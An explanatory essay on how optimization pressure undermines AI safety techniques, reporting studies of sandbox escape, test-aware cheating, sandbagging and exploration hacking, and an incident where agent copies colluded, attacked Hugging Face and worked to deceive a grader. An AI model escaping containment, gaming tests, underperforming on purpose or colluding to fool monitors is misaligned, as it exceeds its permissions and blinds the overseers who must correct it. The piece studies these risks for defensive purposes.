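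Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). In most of them, a model could succeed only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The drop may well be a real improvement, but Mythos 5.2 is also the model most inclined to suspect a test, so it may have held back for that reason. The rates alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic also uses monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research.

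In one outside experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the LessWrong writer peralice tried to measure the effect directly. Peralice gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

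The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. It used a single line that an earlier study had suggested would be especially revealing, so the effect is probably larger than most cues would produce. But a wider set of tests supports the suspicion. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts across peralice's own benchmark, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed checker, and its overall tendency to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders seemed similar to Opus 5.5's.

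As with other kinds of evasion, the cause can't be identified from the pattern alone. It could be training that penalized cheating mostly in environments built to catch it, selection among model versions, or a model that reasons about how to present itself. In any of these cases, more staged tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem, and may make it worse if developers also train on them.

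More realistic tests help, and Anthropic says it is working on them. But a sufficiently realistic test of a dangerous act is difficult to run safely, and models keep getting better at telling tests from real use. Developers also use models to build the tests. O'Brien notes that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both helped debug their own evaluation software, which would give a misaligned model a chance to tamper with it.

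### Scores that are too high

Optimization pressure can also raise a test score. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, then found and decrypted the answers. Recognizing the test gave the model a better result than searching would have.

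Training pressure is a simpler explanation for this than strategy. A model rewarded for getting past automatic checks is likely to look for shortcuts in evaluations too, because they use similar checks.

Cheating can inflate a model's score on a dangerous-capability test. Whether this only leads to harmless extra caution depends on what evaluators do when they notice the cheating. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models on long tasks, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR does not consider these figures robust.

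Scoring a cheating attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, but scoring it as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which nobody knows because it didn't try. The low score may therefore understate the model's ability, as it does with sandbagging, even though the model was trying to score well. In some tests the cheating also demonstrates a dangerous ability, as when a model breaks into the computer that holds the answers instead of doing the exercise.

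The spread also weakens one of Clymer's safeguards. He suggests that evaluators might detect a sandbagging model because it scores below the trend set by earlier models. When the highest estimate for one model is at least 24 times the lowest, only enormous underperformance would be noticeable.

### What the developer hopes to find

A company that finds a dangerous capability may have to delay or restrict a product, so it stands to gain from a low score. That incentive can affect the result without any fraud, because developers decide which tests to run, how long to keep trying and what counts as crossing a threshold. They can favor the convenient answer in each decision.

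Anthropic's threshold for AI research, for example, is whether AI is doubling the pace of the company's own progress. The system card for Mythos 5.2 estimated the acceleration at 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and the company concluded that the model did not reach the threshold. Mowshowitz objects that such an interval can't justify a confident "no", since 32 of 100 repetitions of the estimate came out at 2 or more. METR had also estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic with a somewhat later model, at about 1.9 times and possibly as high as 3.

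The day after the release, Anthropic said in an investor filing that it had met the threshold after all. The rule covers acceleration that the company observes or expects, and Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models. Mowshowitz thinks the current model had already met the threshold.

According to Mynavi News' *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表 性能と速度を向上、API料金は20％引き下げ* (2026), the company also limited the model itself during training, deliberately holding at the level of Opus 5.5 some research abilities that could directly speed up AI development. Mowshowitz considers it plausible that the aim was to stay below a factor of 2. If the model never acquired the abilities, its lower score is accurate, and the threshold is meant to encourage such reductions in dangerous capability. If training only stopped the model from displaying them, the score understates what it can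 do. Testing on demonstrations of the same tasks, as in the auditing games, would help distinguish the two cases.

A developer can change what a score means without changing the model or the test. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic revised its description of the higher biological threshold. A model used to meet the threshold if it could significantly help people trying to make novel weapons, but now it must be able to replace scarce human experts. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz argues that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross, because a model could remove other obstacles without replacing an expert. He also criticizes the system card for calling the change a clarification when the policy calls it a revision.

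Anthropic has a reasonable defence. It published the interval that its critic used against it, brought in outside testers and adopted the stricter conclusion about AI research within a day. A developer set on hiding a capability would have disclosed less. Anthropic also released Opus 5.5 with expanded biological safeguards although it judged that the model fell short of CB-2, so public safety did not rest entirely on that judgment.

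But disclosure lets outsiders see a convenient choice only after the developer has made it. Such a choice would be harder to make if developers committed to a threshold before running the test. Mowshowitz asks what results on the biological and cyber tests would have changed Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.2, and finds no answer in the system card. He admits he doesn't know where the threshold should be either.

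## Which premises do the four techniques share?

Developers seldom rely on a single technique. A company might train a model with RLHF, run probes on its activations, have a second model review its work and test it for dangerous capabilities, hoping that one check will catch what another misses. Safety engineers call this defence in depth. Buhl and colleagues similarly hope that several independent arguments might make a decent safety case even if each has flaws.

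*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the benefit of combining safeguards depends on whether they fail independently. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together about once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail together 10% of the time, as often as a single safeguard would.

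### Chains and stacks

Suppose four checks each miss 10% of a model's failures. If the misses are independent, all four miss 0.1⁴ = 0.01% of failures. If the checks all miss the same failures, that figure is 10%. Real safeguards probably lie somewhere in between.

If half of each check's misses had one common cause, all four checks would miss the 5% of failures where that cause is present. In the other 95%, each check would independently miss about 5.3%, which keeps its total at 10%. All four would then miss together with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053⁴, or about 5%, which is 500 times the 0.01% for fully independent checks. A developer who measured the checks one at a time would see no difference, since each would still miss 10%. Adding a fifth check of the same kind would cut the independent figure to 0.001% but leave the common-cause figure at about 5%. Even if only one in a hundred of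 each check's misses had a common cause, all four checks would miss together about 0.11% of the time, eleven times as often as independent ones.

Shared causes of failure greatly weaken a stack of safeguards, but they slightly help the safety argument for a single technique, which needs every premise to be true. If four premises are each 90% likely and independent, the argument holds with probability 0.9⁴, or 0.66. With the same common cause, it holds with probability 0.95 × 0.947⁴, or about 0.77. The probability is higher because one false premise is enough to defeat the argument, so a cause that makes all four false at once does no extra damage, and the failures fall into fewer cases.

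Dung and Mai assessed seven alignment techniques against seven possible failure conditions. They judged that RLHF and its variant with AI raters share almost all their weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering, which adjusts the activations linked to a concept such as honesty, looked complementary. Of the two, only representation engineering could fail in their analysis if a model fakes good behaviour from early in training, and only debate could fail if models collude. They call the analysis exploratory, and it leaves out capability evaluations.

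The favourable verdict on debate relies on theorems about debaters who play well. A model that fakes good behaviour might not play well in training, which Buhl and colleagues treat as a major gap in the case for debate. The gap concerns a premise that debate shares with other techniques.

| Technique | Reinforcement learning reaches the behaviour it is meant to change | Separate copies of a model do not coordinate |
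|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Needed | Needed if models do the rating |
| Debate | Needed | Needed |
| Interpretability | Needed if the tool's result serves as a reward | Needed if models analyse the results |
| Capability evaluation | Needed if testers use reinforcement learning for elicitation | Needed if models grade the answers |

### Behaviour that training never reaches

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the model tries. In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. If one answer in eight succeeds, training moves the model toward it, but if all eight get the same score, the reward gives no direction. In a training run that samples 50,000 answers, a model that succeeds 1% of the time will produce about 500 successes to learn from, while one that succeeds once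 in a million tries has about a 5% chance of producing any.

A success rate that low usually means that the task is too hard, but it could also mean that the model is avoiding the successful answers. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines exploration hacking as a model strategically altering what it tries during reinforcement learning to influence the outcome. The paper counts a case only if the model can do the task, for example because it succeeds on a similar prompt or after a small change to its weights.

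A model gains from the premise being false if it has aims that training would change or is hiding an ability. The signs visible to the developer depend on the model's strategy. A model that hides a dangerous ability during elicitation may produce a flat reward curve, as if training had failed. A debater that withholds one kind of argument may improve at first, then plateau below its best play. In RLHF, a model might earn full reward while trying only behaviour that leaves its existing aims intact, and the reward curve would look normal.

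Jang and colleagues list five things that exploration hacking requires. The model must recognize that it is in training and that its scores will shape its later behaviour. It must be inclined to reason strategically about this, find a strategy that would succeed, and act on it consistently. Finally, the strategy must survive training that pushes against it.

According to Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, this is easier when the model already knows which actions would earn a high reward, and when those actions are so unlike the low-reward ones that random variation won't produce them. For example, a model that knows a secret fact can just never mention it. Playing a game slightly badly in every group of sampled moves is harder, because some moves will be better than intended and training will reinforce them. A model that doesn't know which of ten approaches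 is best can still keep training from revealing it by always using the same one. That would stop the model from learning a new skill, but it wouldn't hide one it already had.

### Models that resisted training

In 2024, researchers trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Reinforcement learning mostly recovered the hidden ability. Jang and colleagues later trained 14-billion-parameter models to follow deliberate strategies for doing badly instead, then tried to recover their performance with reinforcement learning.

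On one set of programming tasks, a model that had only been told to underperform returned to normal performance within 100 training steps, while a model trained to underperform kept doing so for more than 500. The strategy for underperforming also mattered. On multiple-choice biology questions, a model that aimed for any wrong answer rose from 25% accuracy to over 50%. A model that chose by a fixed rule unrelated to the question did not improve, even though it followed its strategy less reliably than the first model did. A fixed rule tends to give the same answer throughout a group, which leaves GRPO no differences in reward to learn from. Training was harder to resist on tasks with partial credit, because different answers passed different tests.

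Some of the models held back only when a marker in the prompt suggested a safety test. On programming tasks, one such model passed about 65% of tests without the marker and about 20% with it, and reinforcement learning hardly changed the lower figure. On biology questions with a search tool, another became more accurate during training without the marker and less accurate with it, although training rewarded accuracy in both cases. A developer who looked only at unmarked tasks would have concluded that training worked.

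These models were easy to detect. A monitor given only their final answers could distinguish them from models that really were less able. Adding a moderate amount of random noise to their weights raised their scores on marked tasks, which noise doesn't normally do. Training on good examples from a smaller model restored their programming performance within about 100 steps, which fits the success of weak supervisors in the sandbagging experiments. But the researchers had trained the resistance into one family of models and tested it against one algorithm.

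They also tested existing frontier models without training them. When the prompt said only that the model was in training, nearly all the models either answered honestly or withheld hazardous information for safety reasons. When a fuller prompt encouraged strategic thinking and supplied a plan for underperforming, accuracy fell by up to about 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

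In a further test, twelve models had to find the information in files. A grader model classified 23.3% of attempts as exploration hacking when the files were most informative and 17.9% when they were least informative. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models don't do this spontaneously. The 17.9% rate casts some doubt on that conclusion, although even the sparsest files gave the models information about their training that real runs might not. More of the models reasoned about training than acted on their reasoning, and the tests don't show whether any of them could have continued exploration hacking under real training.

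### What an exploration guarantee would say

If developers have good demonstrations, they can train the model to imitate them, so that it no longer chooses what to try. Redwood Research argues that this brings out ability up to the level of the demonstrations or of the model's ability to imitate them, whichever is lower. Imitation might stop the model from holding back in general, which would help on other tasks, or only on inputs like the demonstrations. Human demonstrations may also miss methods that suit a model better than a person.

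Debate is for questions on which nobody can supply superhuman demonstrations, so Buhl and colleagues ask for an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the model isn't forgoing much reward by leaving strategies untried. One way to state such a guarantee is

J(π′) ≤ J(π) + δ for every policy π′ in a stated set.

Here J is average reward, π is the trained policy and δ is a small allowance. The set must include every policy the model could have reached with full exploration and a realistic training budget. In debate, the condition must hold for each debater while the other stays fixed. A levelled-off reward curve doesn't show that the condition holds, because it reflects only the strategies the model tried.

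Buhl and colleagues have no such guarantee yet, but they suggest several starting points. Developers could sample many answers from a weaker model they trust and keep the best. If those answers earn an average reward of 0.7 and the trained model averages 0.6, the trained model is earning less than it could. But if it averages 0.8, the comparison doesn't show whether it could have reached 0.95. Developers could also freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward doesn't fall much, it was probably playing close to its best. But the opponent might be holding back too, especially if it is a copy of the same model.

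Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that a guarantee will need new methods for looking inside the model. Debate would then depend partly on the premises of interpretability, so a developer could no longer count the two as independent checks.

A guarantee about reward is also only as good as the reward itself. In RLHF, full exploration removes one way for training to fail but makes overoptimization more likely. Such a guarantee also would not rule out a model that earns full reward in training but behaves differently elsewhere.

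### Copies that work together

Debate assumes that two copies of a model will oppose each other, and model-based grading assumes that a grader won't favour the model it grades. If the copies share an aim beyond the current score, they gain by not exposing one another, so the pressure on this premise is strategic. Debate discourages this, because a debater that lets a false claim pass is likely to lose. A grader faces no such penalty unless the developer provides one. Buhl and colleagues plan to use a model that simulates human judges, and their main worry is that it might deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the debaters.

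In July 2026, copies of OpenAI's models coordinated on a large scale although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the findings of two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI. The company had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents with impossible exercises began looking for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a software service they all used. They turned the service into a message board.

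Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. Their main aim was apparently to learn how the exercises were scored, and they recognized that the attack was outside their task. They could already produce answers that would have passed, but they believed a grader would read their records to see how they had obtained those answers, a check OpenAI had not set up. Much of their joint work went into deceiving that grader.

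Some agents risked failing their own exercises to get information for the other agents. This is some evidence against the expectation that each copy of a reward-seeking model will care only about its own task and so will readily report another copy's misconduct. It isn't decisive, because recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and some of the agents they pressed already believed the grader would disqualify them. Another agent abandoned a risky experiment after weighing it against its own chance of passing.

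The agents often coordinated clumsily. They overwrote one another's work, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead. METR never saw them find a general way to fool the scorer. But they understood one another's terse messages surprisingly easily, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Two debaters with the same weights would have the same advantage, and they could communicate through the debate itself.

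The incident shows that developers can't establish the premise just by giving copies separate tasks in separate environments. They would also have to examine every service the copies share. The incident is much weaker evidence about debate, because all the agents wanted to pass the same kind of test and none was rewarded for exposing another. About 95% of the agents were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. That training may have created their disposition to cooperate, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose. The agents wrote to each other in text that people could later read, so the incident provides little evidence about whether copies could coordinate without messages.

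The investigators had to rely on the same premise. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, far too many to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse them. METR found that these analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. It noticed no case of the analysts lying, but couldn't rule out that they had deliberately misled the investigators. At least 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified. As far as METR could tell, all of these falsifications were small tests.

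Developers can close the channels they know about, reward monitors for reporting misconduct, or have a weaker model they trust do the grading. Finding out through training whether two copies of a model would cooperate is harder. Redwood Research considers a model that knows a secret signal that would make a monitor let its actions pass. Developers might try to expose the signal by rewarding the model for getting past the monitor, but the model can defeat this test for coordination by never using the signal, which is a form of exploration hacking.

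### One motive behind several failures

A model that wants to avoid being changed has the same reason to hold back in RLHF, in debate training and in elicitation. If it can also recognize these situations, all three may fail on the same behaviour. This motive and ability together are the kind of common cause that raised the figure from 0.01% to 5%.

Training against a single tool need not weaken the others in this way. Suppose a probe and an outside reviewer each miss 10% of a model's lies, and the developer trains the model against the probe until it tells only lies that the probe misses. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the probe's, the reviewer will still miss about 10% of the new lies, because its verdicts never affected the reward. If the probe also misses half of the lies that the reviewer misses, the reviewer will miss about 50% of the new lies. These figures are also illustrative,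 and assume that training doesn't favour some of the probe's blind spots over others. The reviewer gets worse only to the extent that its errors are correlated with the probe's, and developers can limit that correlation by building the two tools from different models and data.

But training pressure on one check can also produce a strategic model that works against another. In Anthropic's experiments on reward hacking, training rewarded a model only for cheating on programming tasks, yet the model went on to sabotage work on detecting such cheating.

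Developers can test whether their checks fail independently by running all of them on the same staged failures. Out of 1,000 staged failures, the four independent checks in the earlier example would all miss 0.1 on average, and the four with a common cause would all miss about 50. That difference would be easy to see, but only if the staged failures include the common cause. If researchers write the failures themselves, or take them from a model with no reason to evade the checks, the checks may look independent and still fail together on a model that does have a reason to evade them.

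## How much of each technique's safety rests on premises that optimization pushes against?

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (March 2023), Adam Gleave and Euan McLean of FAR.AI compare alignment techniques in a risk matrix. For each technique, they rate whether the main system could exploit errors in its helper, such as a reward model, a debate judge or an auditing tool, and whether it has an incentive to.

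### Ability and incentive

The main system's ability to exploit a helper depends on its computing power and on what it knows. It may have only a general idea of how developers will test it, or be able to query the helper and see the results, or have the helper's weights and source code. Its incentive to exploit the helper is high when the helper supplies the training signal, because training then rewards exploiting the helper's errors. The incentive also rises if the main system understands its own situation.

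| Technique | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, such as RLHF | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools, such as adversarial testing and transparency tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

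Gleave and McLean call the ratings subjective and give no formula for combining the two factors. But if low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, multiplying the two factors gives 6, 6, 2, 3 and 2, which ranks the techniques in the same order as the ratings do.

Imitation learning scores well because training only rewards matching people's demonstrations, but this also limits the model to roughly human performance. Iterated distillation and amplification tries to exceed that limit by having an imitation-trained model question copies of itself. Such a model has good information about its own weaknesses, so it is well able to find questions that would lead its copies into error, but it has a reason to avoid them.

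Auditing tools get a low rating for ability because the model may have little information about the tests, can't practise against them and has at most indirect control over its own weights. But Gleave and McLean warn that developers still apply some optimization pressure against the tool if they use it to decide whether to abort a training run or change its settings. If developers put the tool's result into the reward, the incentive rating rises to high, and practice may raise the ability rating to medium. If both ratings rise, their product goes from 2 to 6, the same as for RLHF.

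The matrix covers one kind of failure, the exploitation of a helper model. It has no row for dangerous-capability evaluations, although adversarial testing is similar. It also leaves out premises about people, such as the assumption that a developer wants to know the true answer.

### Twenty-two premises

Together, the safety arguments for the four techniques depend on 22 premises. The table counts a premise that faces more than one kind of pressure once for each kind.

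| | RLHF | Debate | Interpretability | Capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Can face training pressure | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Can face selection pressure | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Can face strategic pressure | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Face no pressure in any use | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| What follows if all hold | The model behaves well, in training and in use | Its answers are mostly correct, and the setting tolerates the rest | The model lacks the property that the tool looks for | The harm it could do stays below a limit |
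| Would a failure be visible? | Not in the reward, which keeps rising; fresh ratings or a better judge may reveal it | Not in the debaters' rewards, if the judge is wrong | Rarely, because a blind tool and a harmless model give the same result | Rarely if the model holds back; often if it cheats, since transcripts may show how |
| A change that removes a pressure | Grading with hidden tests that the policy can't reach, where such tests exist | A protocol in which the critic can win without finding the flaw | Keeping the result out of the reward and out of the choice between versions | Training on correct demonstrations before measuring the score |

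Optimization pushes against every premise in at least one use, except the premises that a single score can represent raters' preferences and that a proxy task tracks the real danger. The others differ in how easily a developer can avoid the pressure. In RLHF, developers can't avoid training pressure on the reward model, because the purpose of the training is to raise that model's score. The same is true of the judge in debate. Developers can avoid most of the training and selection pressure on interpretability by using the result only as a final check. The changes in the last row all have drawbacks, and some of them replace one premise with another.

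### Three regimes

How much a good result should reassure a developer depends on what is pushing against the technique.

When optimization is weak, the policy stays close to the reference model, developers choose between two or three versions, and they run each audit once. The premises under pressure then do little damage, because optimization selects few of the cases where they fail. RLHF does well because the policy mostly gives ordinary answers, and a reward model that scores those accurately improves the policy. Capability evaluations also do fairly well, since their main errors are unskilled testing and poor proxy tasks, which developers can reduce with more work. Debate helps less when raters can judge the answers unaided, and the early experiments without training had mixed results. Interpretability is the least dependable for broad conclusions, because its tools make mistakes and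 leave much of the model unexplained even when nothing exploits the gaps.

When training pressure is strong and the model has no plans of its own, RLHF drops from first place to last in the ranking. It needs a reward model that accurately scores the answers training selects, but training increasingly selects answers that the reward model overrates. Debate probably does better, since a trained critic kept accuracy from falling in Google DeepMind's experiments. Those experiments used only mathematics problems with definite answers, so they support the ranking only weakly.

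Capability evaluations do best in this regime, along with any probe that is kept out of training. A model without plans has no motive to underperform, and if it has learned to cheat, its test scores will more often be too high than too low. But both techniques can lose this advantage if developers reward the model for passing the probe or for not displaying a dangerous ability.

The order changes again if the model acts strategically. Capability evaluations that rely on prompting drop to the bottom, because the model may be scoring low on purpose. Training the model on demonstrations restores much of their value, unless it can tell training from use. RLHF does little to correct a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes training. Debate also depends on the model trying its best strategies and on two copies of it opposing each other.

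That leaves interpretability ranked first, since a model has had much more practice at controlling what it writes than at controlling its activations. But ranking first doesn't make it reliable. Its tools were already the least dependable under weak optimization, and a strategic model is no reason to trust them more. This last ranking also rests more on argument than the other two, because researchers have mostly studied strategic behaviour in models they trained or instructed to show it.

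### The 2023 ratings after three years

Evidence since 2023 supports the high rating for RLHF. Researchers have found policies that make wrong answers more convincing to raters and policies that exploit a reward model while their success rate rises.

A commenter on the FAR.AI post thought the danger was overstated, because if people keep rating the policy's current answers, the reward model only has to be accurate about those answers. Its vulnerability would then mean that people have to provide more ratings, and the commenter expected larger models to need fewer. The reply was that the number of ratings could still grow enormously if people had to correct most of the errors one at a time. The objection also assumes that people recognize the errors when they see them.

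The estimate of a high incentive for debate has also held up, since DeepMind's critic learned to win by bluster. But competition between the debaters limited the damage, so the experiments so far don't support rating debate as risky overall as RLHF.

The rating for auditing tools has held up worst. It is still reasonable for a tool that developers use once, but companies now run probes and other monitors during training and act on the alarms, as Gleave and McLean feared. Gleave and McLean also relied on the main system having only partial knowledge of the tests. That protects less than it did in 2023, because models now recognize tests more often and can search for the details, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

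### Why the count misleads

The simplest comparison, by the share of each technique's premises that optimization can push against, would rank RLHF as the safest of the four, which contradicts most of the evidence. The share is 80% for RLHF, 83% for capability evaluations, and 100% for both debate and interpretability.

The shares also depend on how the list divides up the premises, even when the technique stays the same. Splitting the premise that raters prefer better answers into three (that raters have enough time, know the subject and ignore style) would give RLHF six loaded premises out of seven, or 86%. Merging the premises about the reward model's accuracy and the KL penalty instead would give it three out of four, or 75%.

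Counting premises also treats them as equally important. Debate has four premises under possible strategic pressure and RLHF has only one, but a model that fakes good behaviour during training needs to make only that one false for RLHF to fail. And as Yudkowsky concedes in his dialogue on security, a short list of premises doesn't help if one of them is false.

Finally, the techniques do different jobs, which makes it hard to compare their safety. RLHF changes a model, while a capability evaluation measures one. If RLHF fails, the developer has a worse model, whereas a failed evaluation leaves the model unchanged but may lead the developer to release it with too few safeguards. Suppose RLHF leaves one model in ten with a dangerous tendency, and an evaluation wrongly clears 30% of those models. About 3% of all models then reach the public with the danger undetected. Halving either figure would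 halve that share, if improving one technique doesn't affect the other.

### Weighing the premises

A better method gives each premise a weight:

weight = chance that it is false × harm if it is false × (1 − chance of noticing in time).

An estimate of how likely a premise is to be false should include the effect of any optimization pressure against it. For a reward model, this means estimating the chance of serious errors among the answers training will select, rather than among ordinary answers.

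The table applies this to a capability evaluation. All the numbers are invented. Harm runs from 0 to 100, where 100 means releasing a very dangerous model as if it were harmless.

| Premise | Harm | Chance of noticing | Chance false, no plans | Chance false, strategic model | Weight, no plans | Weight, strategic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy task tracks the danger | 50 | 50% | 20% | 20% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
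| Testers bring out enough ability | 30 | 50% | 30% | 30% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| The model tries | 100 | 20% | 2% | 30% | 1.6 | 24.0 |
| The model behaves alike in tests and in use | 60 | 20% | 5% | 40% | 2.4 | 19.2 |
| The score reflects the task, not a shortcut | 10 | 70% | 20% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The developer wants the true answer | 50 | 40% | 10% | 10% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Total | | | | | 17.1 | 56.3 |

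If the model has no plans, more than half of the total comes from the proxy task and the testers' skill, which face little or no pressure. The developer should spend money on better laboratory trials and more experienced testers. Looking only for premises under optimization pressure would be a mistake, because an ordinary error can be both likely and harmful.

With a strategic model, those two premises contribute only 17% of the total. Suppose the developer trains the model on correct demonstrations, and this cuts the chance that it is still holding back from 30% to 5%. The weight of the premise that the model isn't holding back falls from 24 to 4, and the total falls to 36.3. More than half of what remains comes from the premise that the model behaves alike in tests and in use, so further demonstrations would do little good, and the money would be better spent on more realistic tests.

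Dividing the list of premises differently changes their total weight much less than it changes their number. If the proxy-task premise were split into two independent premises, each false 10.6% of the time, the chance that at least one is false would still be 20%, and their combined weight would be 5.3 instead of 5.0. The total rises slightly because adding the weights counts the harm twice when both premises fail. For the same reason, the totals are somewhat too high whenever failures occur together.

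The method's obvious weakness is that nobody knows the right numbers, especially the chance that a model is strategic. It can still show how much a number matters. With these figures for harm and noticing, the premise that the model tries outweighs the proxy-task premise if the chance that it is false exceeds 6.25%. Two colleagues who put that chance at 15% and 40% can therefore agree on what to work on first, but a third who puts it at 1% would disagree with both about that.

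### Safety cases

The premises behind a technique have to be stated before anyone can judge how much its safety rests on them. Safety cases, like the one AISI sketched for debate, put those premises in writing. Companies already use safety cases in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines how the practice might carry over to the most advanced AI systems.

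The writer of a safety case starts with the main claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. For example, a developer might claim that a model won't leave its sandbox during training. The developer could support this by arguing either that the model can't find a way out or that monitors will stop any attempt in time. The first argument needs evidence about the model's ability, which assumes that the model tried its best in tests. The second needs evidence that the monitors recognize attempts they haven't seen before. A reviewer can then ask what would benefit if each claim were false.

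In September 2026, after a summer of incidents with its agents, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its process. It said it relied more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls as models get broader access.

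Some of the September guidelines deal with selection pressure inside the company. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, explains that several senior managers should review the safety case and each should be able to veto the run. The people who lead the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, and the run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. These rules make it riskier for a manager to accept a convenient premise. But the managers still work for a company that loses money when a run stops, so the rules only reduce the pressure.

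One of the guidelines may create new pressure. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognize tests, and to block a run when recognition passes a set threshold. If developers measure recognition by how often a model mentions being tested, they will keep versions that rarely mention it, including versions that recognize tests just as often and say nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 has already shown this kind of gap between recognizing tests and mentioning them. A measure based on the model's internals would avoid this problem, but the threshold would then put selection pressure on the interpretability tool.

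The guidelines also ask for worst-case stress tests, an account of the remaining risks, and dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a run has gone wrong and work out why. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the list a good one to aspire to but worries about the habit of enumerating. He doesn't think completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. His worry concerns a premise that every safety case needs, which is that its list of premises is complete.

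OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research is an example of making premises explicit. Apollo will examine claims about training incentives and about whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. It will also examine whether strong evaluations and red teaming fail to elicit subversion, and whether models have refrained from attempting it during internal use. These last two claims depend on the claim about detectable reasoning. A record without any attempts in internal use is good evidence only if monitors would have detected an attempt, and failure to elicit subversion is good evidence only if the model didn't recognize the tests. If the reasoning behind subversion wouldn't be detectable, both claims lose most of their support.

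Outsiders can examine such claims only as far as their access allows. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's assessors lack the employee-level access that Sam Altman had pledged, including access to the company's internal chat. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired argue that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants.

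### Surviving one's own tests

A safety case depends on its evidence, and much of that evidence comes from the developer's own tests. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape the systems that contain them. If they fail, the containment may be sound, or the models may not have tried hard enough, since a strategic model would have a reason to hide an escape route. Outside testers can catch some of what such exercises miss. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in autumn 2026. The discovery was partly a success for OpenAI, which had launched a campaign to look for such weaknesses, but it also shows that the company's own tests had not been enough.

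The computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini has seen a whole field make this mistake. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, he recalls how his colleagues tried to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny changes that cause large errors. One classifier correctly labelled a picture of a cat with 88% confidence, but after a barely visible change it labelled the picture guacamole with 99% confidence. Researchers wrote more than nine thousand papers on the problem in about ten years and, in Carlini's judgment, made very limited progress.

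The failure is striking because testing a defence should have been easy. Training adjusts a classifier's weights in whatever direction reduces its errors. An attacker can attack any classifier trained this way by using the same method to adjust the picture in whatever direction increases the errors.

Carlini tested a defended image classifier from a leading security conference. It classified 92% of ordinary pictures correctly. When he ran the designers' own attack on a sample of pictures, accuracy rose to 100%, although an attack should lower it. He changed one character of the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. The designers had correctly reported that their attack failed, but it failed because of an error in its code.

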